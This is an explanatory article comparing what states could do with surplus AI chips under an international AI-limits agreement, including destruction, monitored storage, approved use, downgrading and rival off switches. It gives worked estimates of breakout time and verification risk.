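# Destroying surplus AI chips, storing them under monitoring, or letting them run approved work

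## What could be done with surplus AI chips

Surplus AI chips are the specialised processors that a state would still own but could no longer use freely after joining an international agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI). No agreement in force requires any state to give up chips. Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. Semafor noted in July 2026 that China's top diplomat had spoken the month before of speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation. Researchers have drafted limits on AI, including one set written article by article, but they disagree about what to do with the hardware. States could destroy surplus chips, seal them in storage, run them only on approved work, downgrade them, or keep them running while giving a rival the ability to shut them off.

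### Chips, clusters, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, does the arithmetic for training and running AI models, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU that performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

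No single chip is fast enough or has enough memory to train a large model, so operators put several in each server (commonly eight for the H100), connect the servers with fast network links, and split the computation across the cluster. The largest AI data centres hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication. Inference runs a finished model without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot replies to a customer. Most AI chips can do both training and inference, so an inspector who counts the chips in a building learns how much computing the owner could do there, but not whether the owner is training a new model or serving customers with an existing one.

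### Where a surplus would come from

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and of uninspected clusters.

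| Activity or equipment | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents | No monitoring |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Monitoring, in a declared facility |
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Further training of a finished model above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

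Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university laboratory's.

The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training because small clusters train slowly. The length of a training run is the number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, their speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and half of peak performance. Under these assumptions, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating with one small hidden cluster would be slow. But 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours, so an agreement with this ceiling could not leave a large data centre unmonitored for even a few hours.

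The ceiling is also lower than the amount of compute leading developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban on training above that level would end the training of new frontier models, and the chips now used for this work would no longer be needed for it.

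A great many chips are involved. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates this year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion. How much of the resulting capacity goes into making new models is less certain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, guessed that "maybe half" does at the frontier companies in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026.

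Not all of that half would become surplus. Kokotajlo expects that companies under a cap on research computing would use the freed chips to serve customers, and that prices would fall a little. The size of the surplus therefore depends on how freely an agreement lets owners switch from training to inference, and on whether inspectors can confirm the switch. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would also have to control inference if developers had already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running. In that case, far more chips would be surplus.

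### The five options and who favours them

Destruction means breaking chips beyond repair while inspectors watch. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reaches some level of capability, because each could easily check the other's compliance. He thinks this would probably be worse than a well-executed broader deal that kept the chips in productive use. If both countries destroyed the same fraction, the United States would probably lose several chips for every Chinese one, since the Carnegie Endowment found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The ratio between the two countries' stocks would not change.

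The MIRI draft does not require anyone to destroy working chips, but it regulates how owners dispose of them. Broken and surplus chips count as functional until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction, and owners need its permission to salvage or resell components.

Permitted use keeps surplus chips running on workloads that the agreement approves, under monitoring. This is the main option in the MIRI draft. States would have 120 days to find their clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, and their operators could keep running old models or non-AI work. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues call this consolidation the only feasible option at present short of physically destroying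 all existing stocks. They reason that today's chips have few security features, so inspectors must know where a chip is before they can check what it does. Two to five years of development might produce chips that report on themselves reliably, which would make consolidation less important.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, would also keep chips in use, with far fewer limits on growth. Under its recommended course, Plan A, the two powers would forbid rapid, automated AI research and develop AI slowly and openly until about 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments would trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them into licensed data centres open to each other's auditors. Companies could still train new models there, up to a capability ceiling that both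 countries would raise at the same pace.

The stock of chips also keeps growing under Plan A. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a co-author of the plan, defends this growth, arguing that plentiful computing would let developers use methods that are safer but less efficient, and that governments can guard chips more easily than they can guard algorithms, which leak. The people behind the project put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours.

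Sealed storage means switching chips off and keeping them intact at a site where seals, cameras or resident inspectors would reveal any attempt to use or remove them. MIRI and the AI Futures Project both include a version, but neither makes it the main plan. In the MIRI draft it is a fallback. If the technical body cannot establish that hardware is obeying the rules, the operator must power it off, and inspectors must keep confirming that it stays off. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, each side would keep chips in "cold storage" to return to if the deal collapsed. This is a hedge stockpile, a reserve that a state keeps in case an agreement or a rival's restraint fails. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research nonprofit Forethought, gives the shares of stored chips as 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else, in line with their holdings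 before the deal.

Downgrading alters a chip or cluster so that it can do less. The MIRI draft would let the technical body restrict the speed of the links between chips, how fast the chips calculate or read memory, and the numerical precision they use. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data throughout the run, while chips that run a finished model (inference) generally exchange less. Slower links could therefore make a cluster unsuitable for training but still useful for inference. Kokotajlo's interviewers at 80,000 Hours list "inference-only retrofit kits" among the devices that engineers should start building now. Both proposals treat such measures as aids to monitoring, and neither presents downgrading as a complete solution to the surplus.

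The remaining option leaves chips running at full capacity but lets a rival stop them. Plan A applies it to chips built after the deal. These chips would either depend on codes that the other country must keep sending or sit in data centres within that country's reach. The MIRI draft mentions a milder form, in which the coalition's Executive Council could deactivate chips remotely when it cannot verify compliance. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act by consensus, so either country could apparently block an order to switch off its own chips.

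Some critics would rather keep the surplus from growing. In the Plan A scenario, computing capacity rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and about another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought would instead ban new chips and chip factories at the outset and let AI improve slowly through better software. It argues that states could build extra chips later, but would be very reluctant to scrap a huge stock they had already built. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but he considers software progress the irreversible step, because governments cannot uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. Both arguments are plausible, but Forethought's proposal has the advantage of not requiring a government to give up something valuable in the middle of a crisis.

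### Breakout time, verifiability and waste

One of three tests for comparing the options is breakout time. Breakout is a party's return, open or secret, to the activity it had agreed to give up, and breakout time runs from the decision to do so until the party has the forbidden capability. A state can switch a chip that is already running in a data centre to a different task within hours. A stored chip first needs power, cooling and network links, and a state that has destroyed its chips must make or buy new ones. A longer breakout time gives other states more time to notice and respond.

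Verifiability is how confidently other parties can establish that a state is keeping its word. Inspectors must confirm that the declared chips have been dealt with as agreed, which is easier for scrapped chips than for a working data centre. They must also rule out chips that the state holds but has not declared. The five options differ only in the first task, because nothing done to the declared chips helps inspectors rule out undeclared ones. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, about 1.5% of existing chips would go undeclared under any of the options.

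Waste is what a state and its citizens lose when chips do less than they could. It includes the purchase price, the services that inference would have provided, and safety research, since many safety experiments also run on AI chips.

How much weight each test deserves depends on how one expects an agreement to fail. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate, by a colleague of its author, that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. It also gives the author's own estimate of around 20% for the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal or is on course to. Both figures are judgements with no track record behind them. But anyone who shares them has more reason to worry about breakout time than about hidden chips, because if the agreement collapses openly, every chip that still exists becomes available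 for the race.

Few published works compare the options directly. Scher and colleagues discuss them in a single paragraph, replying to the objection that their draft is too lenient. They concede that a state that still has chips might break out quickly, and that decommissioning the chips and chip factories would give others much more time to intervene. They keep the chips anyway, relying on strong verification and a willingness to enforce, and acknowledge that this may not be the best balance. Forethought and the AI Futures Project argue mainly over whether to build more chips, and leave open what to do with existing ones. Governments have faced the equivalent choice with nuclear and chemical weapons, and over several decades they have sealed, converted, held in reserve and destroyed stockpiles.

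## Breakout time from stored and from destroyed chips

Nuclear analysts use "breakout time" to mean how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. They usually leave out the time needed to build the bomb, so the breakout times they quote for Iran are shorter than the time Iran would need to have a usable weapon.

The closest AI equivalent of that uranium is a finished training run big enough to produce the forbidden capability. Nobody knows how big that is, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge when explaining why they set their training limits low. Nuclear inspectors have an agreed figure for how much uranium makes a bomb, but anyone estimating breakout time for AI has to assume a figure. A convenient one is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the approximate size of the largest known training run according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the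 inputs to AI development. That run produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025.

### From the decision to the first day of training

A state with stored chips has to seize them, reinstall any that it moved, restore power, cooling and network links, and train the model. Seizing them is quick if the store is on the state's own soil, because inspectors can report a broken seal but can rarely stop anyone from breaking it. A state that has destroyed its chips has to restart chip factories or divert their output from other customers, wait for finished chips, install them in a data centre, and train the model.

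A state could take days or years to get from seizing stored chips to training on them, depending on what it put away. The quickest case is a data centre that inspectors switched off and sealed with the chips still in their racks. The cables, pipes and network switches are in place, so the operator mainly has to restore power and coolant, test the machines and replace failed parts. Published restart times for large AI clusters after long storage are lacking, but installation times for new racks give some idea. The cloud company CoreWeave (2026) announced in June that it had installed and validated a Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's newest chips. Wiring, cooling and signing off the rack reportedly took about six and a half hours, and a 147-hour stress test followed. A state in a hurry could skip much of the test and accept more breakdowns during training.

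Crated chips take longer to return to use, though manufacturers have been making installation quicker. Dell delivers comparable racks already assembled and tested, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia removed the cables, fans and hoses from inside the Vera Rubin's trays to shorten assembly, which used to take hours. Connecting many racks into a working cluster is slower. *Three Weeks in Batam*, by rikkisnah, an engineer who worked at an Oracle site in Indonesia, describes three weeks of validating, testing, troubleshooting and deploying Nvidia's GB200 systems. Some of that time was probably spent on faults in a new product, which a state reinstalling familiar chips would not face.

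The delay is longer still across the whole industry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag of several months between the sale of a chip and its use, and another Epoch AI estimate assumes one quarter. These lags include shipping and waiting for buildings, so one to three months seems a fair range for crated chips returning to a data centre kept ready for them.

Without such a data centre, the wait is much longer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the power draw of a typical AI data centre at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A million H100s, rated at 700 watts each, would need about 1.4 gigawatts. Developers take about two years to build a gigawatt-scale site, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An agreement could therefore lengthen breakout time from storage by regulating the buildings as well as the chips, for example by requiring owners to crate the chips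 and give the power connection to another user.

### A worked example

Suppose a state has one million H100-equivalents and reaches 40% of their peak speed during training.

- One chip performs 0.4 × 989 trillion, or about 3.96 × 10¹⁴, operations per second.
- One million chips perform 3.96 × 10²⁰ per second.
- Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 3.96 × 10²⁰ gives 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days.

Suppose the state has destroyed the million chips, but factories deliver 100,000 new ones each month and each chip starts training on the day it arrives. The run still needs about 480,000 chip-months of work (one chip-month is one chip running for a month). After *t* months the state has 100,000*t* chips. Its average fleet over the period was half that size, so the chips have done 50,000*t*² chip-months of work. This equals 480,000 when *t*² = 9.6, or after about 3.1 months. The state then has about 310,000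 chips, less than a third of the number it destroyed.

Assuming that each chip starts work on arrival favors the violator, but the assumption is not absurd, because Epoch AI believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly acquired chips in the middle of a training run.

Factory lead time adds to the breakout time. If the factories are already making AI chips for permitted uses, a state can divert the output with almost no wait, because the production line is full of half-finished chips. If the factories are idle, the first chips have to go through the whole process. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes fabrication as hundreds of sequential steps. The manufacturer must then package each processor with its memory. Four months is a reasonable assumption for an idle but intact factory with its staff and materials on hand.

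| Starting point | Before training starts | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips running approved work | Hours | 15 days | About 2 weeks |
| Chips switched off in their racks | 1–3 weeks | 15 days | 3–5 weeks |
| Chips in crates, data centre ready | 1–3 months | 15 days | 1½–3½ months |
| Chips in crates, no data centre | About 2 years | 15 days | About 2 years |
| Chips destroyed, factories running | Almost none | 3 months | About 3 months |
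| Chips destroyed, factories idle | 4 months or more | 3 months | 7 months or more |

The rows for destroyed chips assume that a data centre is ready to take the replacement chips immediately. On these figures, storing the chips and dismantling the data centre would delay a violator far more than destroying the chips and leaving the data centre and the factories intact.

### The same sum with today's figures

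Both the run size and the production rate in the example are out of date. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. That is about tenfold over the 17 months since Grok 4's release (5^(17/12) ≈ 10), so a run on that trend would now take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI's estimates of each chip model's sales in the third quarter of 2025 add up to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents. Quarterly sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which implies production of 9.7 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, or about 3.2 million a month. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in that quarter, 2.5 times the figure for a year earlier.

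Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At the same growth rate, the existing stock would now be above 40 million. The training times below are based on these figures and exclude preparation and lead time.

| Chips available | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million stored | 15 days | 146 days |
| 40 million stored | 9 hours | 4 days |
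| None, plus 100,000 a month | 3.1 months | 9.8 months |
| None, plus 3.2 million a month | 17 days | 53 days |

At today's production rate, destroying a million chips would delay the smaller run by about two days. A state with no chips but the whole world's chip output would finish the larger run three months sooner than a state with a million stored chips and no factories.

The times for 40 million chips are theoretical, because no operator could use them all on one model. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and would need about 98 days for the larger run. A faster run would have to span many sites, which would lose some efficiency. According to Epoch AI, however, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

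The production figure is uncertain too. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two, and Epoch AI sees some statistically insignificant signs that growth has slowed further. This uncertainty changes the result only modestly because the time to rebuild depends on the square root of the production rate. If factories made half as many chips, the violator would need 1.4 times as long.

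### Why destruction depends on controlling production

The square root also limits what production cuts can achieve. An agreement would have to cut output to a quarter to double the rebuilding time, and to a hundredth to increase it tenfold. Destruction therefore delays a breakout for long only if factories stop making AI chips altogether, or if inspectors control where every new chip goes. At 3.2 million chips a month, factories would replace the entire world stock in about a year.

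Low training limits are even easier to break. A state that had destroyed all its chips but received 100,000 new ones a month would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on the fifth day. It would be in breach before most governments could agree on a response, though passing the ceiling would not by itself give it a dangerous model.

Controlling AI chip production looks more feasible than controlling most industries. The supply chain is narrow, according to the draft treaty notes on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process that most AI chips use. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth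 memory that sits beside the processor, and this memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip output in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Inspectors could watch each of these stages, and a state would struggle to copy the whole chain in secret.

The same notes recommend stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips. A chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can turn out chips for much longer, and a state might join the treaty, build its own supply chain and then withdraw. The notes also consider banning new AI chips. That would leave fewer chips to divert, but the world would lose whatever useful work they could have done, and inspectors would still have to visit the plants. MIRI prefers to let production continue under monitoring.

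A ban on AI chips would leave some of the production lines that make them running, because those lines also make phone processors. Inspectors could tell the products apart, since AI chips have large amounts of fast memory and special circuits for matrix multiplication. But a factory making phone chips keeps its engineers, machines and supplies, so a state could switch it back to AI chips much faster than it could build a new one. Closing the lines that make high-bandwidth memory might add more delay with less economic damage, although that memory has other uses.

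### How stored chips age while algorithms improve

All these times assume that chips and training methods stay the same. In practice both improve, and the two trends pull in opposite directions.

New chips make stored ones less useful by comparison. The computing performance of a leading AI chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a chip stored for five years would have about a tenth of the speed of a new one. Developers already stop training frontier models on leading chips a median of 3.9 years after release, based on designs since Nvidia's V100. With Plan A's hundredfold growth, a reserve of all today's chips would equal about 1% of the total by 2033.

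A stored chip becomes slow only in comparison with newer chips. After a decade in a warehouse, a million H100s would still perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 15 days, if they had not failed. If an agreement stopped chip development, stored chips would not fall behind.

Better algorithms, meanwhile, reduce the amount of training that a given capability requires. Researchers express the gain as "effective compute", the amount of computing an older method would have needed for the same result. Most estimates are close together:

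- Epoch AI puts the improvement at threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, also arrives at about threefold, but for running models. The study takes the falling price of using open models and removes the part that cheaper hardware explains.
- Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes in a comparison of such figures.

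MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is the outlier, with an estimated improvement of sixtyfold a year using a weighted average, or sixteenfold using the median. For each level of capability on a standard index, it identifies models that reached the level with less training than any before them, and measures how fast the requirement fell. These rates describe how fast followers catch up with capabilities others have already built. A violator reproducing a known capability would be in the same position, so the higher figures may be more relevant here. But followers can also learn from the outputs of stronger models, and an agreement could cut off some of that help.

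If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of three each year, then after three years one that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take a twenty-seventh as much, and a million stored chips would need 13 hours instead of 15 days. If it falls by a factor of sixteen each year, they would need less than a day after one year. At the threefold rate, a state that rebuilds from nothing at 100,000 chips a month would need 18 days instead of 3.1 months after three years. This fall is proportionally smaller because the time varies with the square root of the compute needed.

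Better algorithms shorten the training stage but do not speed up the other stages, such as installing racks or finishing wafers. As training gets shorter, unsealing, installing, building and manufacturing come to take up almost all of the breakout time. An agreement meant to last for decades should therefore rely more on these physical delays than on the number of chips a state has left.

It is unclear how much algorithms would improve under an agreement. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on them because better algorithms could let a fixed stock of chips do more every year. A limit on computing might slow this research anyway. Epoch AI tested several past innovations on a small version of GPT-2, an early language model. It argues that some of the most important gains depend on scale, while other innovations, such as layer normalisation, help models of every size. If most gains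 appear only in large models, researchers confined to small clusters would have trouble finding or confirming them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the degree of dependence as unsettled.

Halting progress in chips and algorithms would have the side effect of making very long training runs worthwhile. Normally they make little sense, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake them. If progress compounds at a continuous rate *g*, the longest worthwhile run lasts 1/*g*. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, that is 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35), or 0.72 years, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 8.6 months. An agreement that froze algorithms but not hardware would raise the limit to more than three years. Freezing both would remove the limit, and a violator with a small cluster could reasonably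 train one model for many years.

### When one training run is not enough

Breakout time is the time a violator would need to train a single model, and people disagree about whether one model would be decisive. Scher and colleagues fear a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. If one training run could start such a loop, the violator would need only that run. Otherwise, it would have to stay ahead of rivals that responded, which would change the comparison between the options.

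Staying ahead in AI takes much more computing than a single training run. According to *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025), OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models. Developers do much of that research months before they release a model, and Epoch AI allows for this delay when it compares research spending with the cost of final training runs. A violator could skip most of these experiments if it repeated a known training recipe, but not if it wanted to go beyond the frontier.

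In a long contest, the side with more chip factories would eventually win, however many chips either side had in storage at the start. A state that rebuilds at 100,000 chips a month matches a rival's fixed stock of one million after 10 months, and after 20 months it has done as much total computing as the rival.

Destruction would therefore suit the United States better than China, at least on paper. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI, a ratio of about seven to one. But Phillips-Robins cites estimates that American firms would make at least 50 times as much computing power as Chinese ones in 2026. If both countries stored their chips and the deal collapsed, they would resume at about seven to one. If both had destroyed them, they would restart at closer to 50 to one. Because of the square root, China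 would take only about seven times as long to finish a single run, but the square root would not reduce its disadvantage in a race that lasts for years.

American firms mostly design their chips and have TSMC manufacture them in Taiwan, and the memory comes largely from South Korea. If those suppliers refused to help a violator, or a war closed the Taiwanese plants, the United States would have to rely on its smaller domestic capacity. China's supply chain is weaker, but more of it is on Chinese territory. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to prefer storage. Both governments would want to know in advance which factories would keep running.

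The options also differ in how fast a rival could respond to a violation. If both sides keep their chips running on approved work, a violator can start within hours, but its rival can too, so an open violation brings little lasting advantage. If both sides store their chips, a violator gets a head start of a few weeks or months, roughly the time its rival needs to notice, decide and reinstall its own chips. The rival could catch up sooner if its chips were stored in working racks rather than crates, so each government would be tempted to insist that only the other side crate its chips.

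Downgraded chips would give a violator a lead only if it could undo the changes faster than its rival could. If the rival holds an off switch, the violator would have to defeat the switch and then keep the chips running for years without the rival's codes or consent.

Destroying chips slows everyone, including the states that would have to respond to a violation. A violator that secretly began preparing its factories could be months ahead before its rival had any chips. Undeclared chips would also give a violator a larger advantage than under any other option. The AI Futures Project expects 1.5% of chips to go untraced, which would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents today. Those chips could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 24 days, while a rival that had destroyed its stock as agreed would have nothing to respond with until its factories delivered new chips.

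## What inspectors must establish for each option

A long breakout time helps only if other states notice that a breakout has begun. That depends on what inspectors have to prove and how long they must keep proving it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer produced its declared models and outputs as it says, that those models have the properties the rules require, that declared work accounts for all the computing done in known data centres, and that nobody has hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. A destroyed chip can't compute anything, so if the surplus chips are destroyed, inspectors only need to search for hidden chips. If the chips are stored, inspectors must also make the simple check that the known chips are idle. If the chips run approved work, inspectors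 may need to carry out all four tasks.

### Proof about declared chips

To verify destruction, inspectors need to count the chips and watch them being destroyed. They also need to confirm that the chips are genuine and working, because a state could hand over burned-out or counterfeit ones and keep the rest. They can detect this by testing a small random sample. If 5% of a batch is fake, testing 60 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, however large the batch. If 1% is fake, inspectors need to test about 300 for the same chance.

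For storage, inspectors must establish that the chips remain present and unpowered for as long as the agreement lasts. The tools are simple, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to show whether any leave. Secretly running the chips in a large store would be hard, since a million H100s need more than a gigawatt of power. A state that cheated would more likely remove chips and leave dummies in their place, so inspectors would have to repeat the random tests. A state could also break the seals openly, as North Korea and Iran did at nuclear sites, but other countries would at least know about the breach.

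For permitted use, inspectors must establish what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart describe one approach, accounting for chip-hours, in which a data centre shows what its chips have been doing and then argues that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. But a violation may need only a small share of the hours. At the speed assumed in the worked example above, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 40,000 chip-years, which is 4% of the annual capacity of a million H100-equivalents and 0.1% of the annual capacity of 40 million. A run that just reaches the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 80 chip-years.

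Scher and Thiergart rated this kind of proof as difficult in 2024. A year later, Baker and colleagues expected that, until researchers made substantial progress, a determined state could get around monitoring equipment in or attached to the chips. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state that chose its accomplices carefully.

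| Option | What inspectors must show about declared chips | For how long | Likely way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The agreed number of genuine, working chips went into the shredder | Once | Hand over dead or fake chips |
| Sealed storage | Every chip is present and unpowered | Until the agreement ends | Replace chips with dummies |
| Permitted use | The chips ran only approved work | Until the agreement ends | Disguise training as approved work |
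| Downgrading | The alteration works and is still in place | Until the agreement ends | Reverse or bypass it |
| Rival's off switch | The switch works on every chip | Until the agreement ends | Disable the switch |

### The cost of checking continuously

A small yearly risk adds up over a long agreement. Suppose a state has a constant chance *h* per year of diverting stored chips, or misusing running ones, undetected. The chance that it succeeds at least once within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*hT*).

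| Yearly rate *h* | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 5% | 22% | 39% | 63% |

The rates here are illustrative, since nobody has run such an inspection system. If the witnesses to a destruction had a 5% chance of being fooled, the risk would still be 5% after 20 years. If inspectors of stored chips had a 1% chance of being fooled each year, the total risk would reach 5% after about five years. Storing chips instead of destroying them would therefore sacrifice little security in a short agreement but a good deal in one meant to last for decades.

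However, the comparison makes destruction look better than it is. Destruction removes only the risk from old chips, and inspectors must keep watching the chip factories under every option. If a state has a 2% yearly chance of diverting new chips, and storage adds another 1%, the ten-year risk of diversion is 18% with destruction and 26% with storage.

The rate would not stay constant either, because a state is more likely to cheat in a crisis and inspectors learn from their failures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans. Weaker earlier systems did fail. This record is encouraging, but it rests on only a few known attempts at serious cheating and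 would not include undiscovered violations.

### Greenblatt's case for a crude deal

Greenblatt's proposal for partial destruction relies on the difference between checking destruction and checking use. The argument goes as follows:

1. People often object that a US–China deal to slow AI would be too hard to verify and enforce.
2. The difficulty lies in checking use, because inspectors would struggle to show that running chips were not advancing AI capabilities.
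3. Checking destruction is easy.
4. Destroying a fraction of the chips could still help.
5. A crude deal may therefore be within reach when a better one is not.

Scher and colleagues aim for a comprehensive deal. Greenblatt concedes that such a deal, if well executed, would probably be better, because the chips could still be used for safety research or ordinary commercial work.

There is good evidence that destruction is easier to check than use, because the technology for monitoring workloads still needs a lot of development. It is less clear that destroying only some of the chips would help much. If a state destroyed 90% of a million chips and received no new ones, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 146 days instead of 15. But factories could soon replace the destroyed chips, so even a crude deal would need rules on new chips, and inspectors would have to keep checking that those rules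 were followed.

If destruction is to begin when AI reaches a certain capability, the two governments must also agree that it has done so, and a state that wanted to delay could hide its best model. Scher and Thiergart list several obstacles to checking a rival's models, including the difficulty of confirming that inspectors are testing the right one. A fixed date would avoid this, but it would remove the link between destruction and danger that makes the proposal attractive.

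The argument also supports storage almost as well as destruction. A state could seal the same fraction of its chips, and inspectors could initially verify this with the same counts and random tests. Inspectors would have to keep returning, and the chips could be back in use within weeks, but the state would keep property worth billions of dollars. If governments refuse to scrap chips, storage is the obvious next proposal.

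One reply to Greenblatt suggested the START treaties, which cut American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons, as a precedent. Another objected that surplus warheads have no economic use, unless they contain uranium that can become reactor fuel, while even very old GPUs can do useful work. That objection is about economic value, and START is still quite a good precedent for counting. Each side declared the number, type and location of its limited weapons, and the other side checked with satellites and on-site inspections that, as Baker notes, mostly involved simple measurement. Chips would be harder to track than missile silos, though, because silos don't move and a chip fits in a suitcase.

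### Chips that nobody counted

The main objection to Greenblatt's proposal is that a state could leave chips out of its declared count. Suppose a state declares 100 chips, hides another five, and agrees to destroy 90% of its stock. After destroying 90, it has the ten it is allowed plus the five it hid, for a total of 15, or 50% more than intended.

If a state destroys a fraction *f* of its declared chips and hides additional chips equal to a fraction *u* of the declared total, it exceeds its allowance by *u*/(1 − *f*). With 5% hidden, the excess is 10% if the deal requires destroying half the declared chips, 20% if it requires destroying three-quarters, and 500% if it requires destroying 99%. Deep cuts therefore require a much more accurate count than shallow ones. Two governments that could each tolerate a 20% excess, and trusted their counts to within 5%, could safely agree to destroy up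 to three-quarters of their chips.

Greenblatt thinks that intelligence agencies on either side could probably estimate the other's stock to within 5% fairly easily, which would be enough for a minimal deal, because states will not start hiding chips until quite late and ordinary business records will exist. Governments could also show each other how many chips they have. The critic who raised the counting problem doubted that American or Chinese agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might also reasonably distrust sales records that American chip companies had created and shared, especially if it had little time to check them.

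Informed observers' public estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. For 2025, Epoch AI lists totals of about 700,000 chips from the brokerage Bernstein and 805,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. But an American official told Congress that Huawei's capacity for the year was 200,000 at most, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Huawei's leading chip that year used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI suspects that the official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China, in which case the American government may also have known the larger number. Even so, the gap between the public figures is a reason not to rush agreement on a count.

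The forecasts for 2026 are no closer:

- Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, with about a third relying on stockpiled or smuggled memory.
- Huawei itself planned for up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), including existing inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.
- JP Morgan predicted 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese producers, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.
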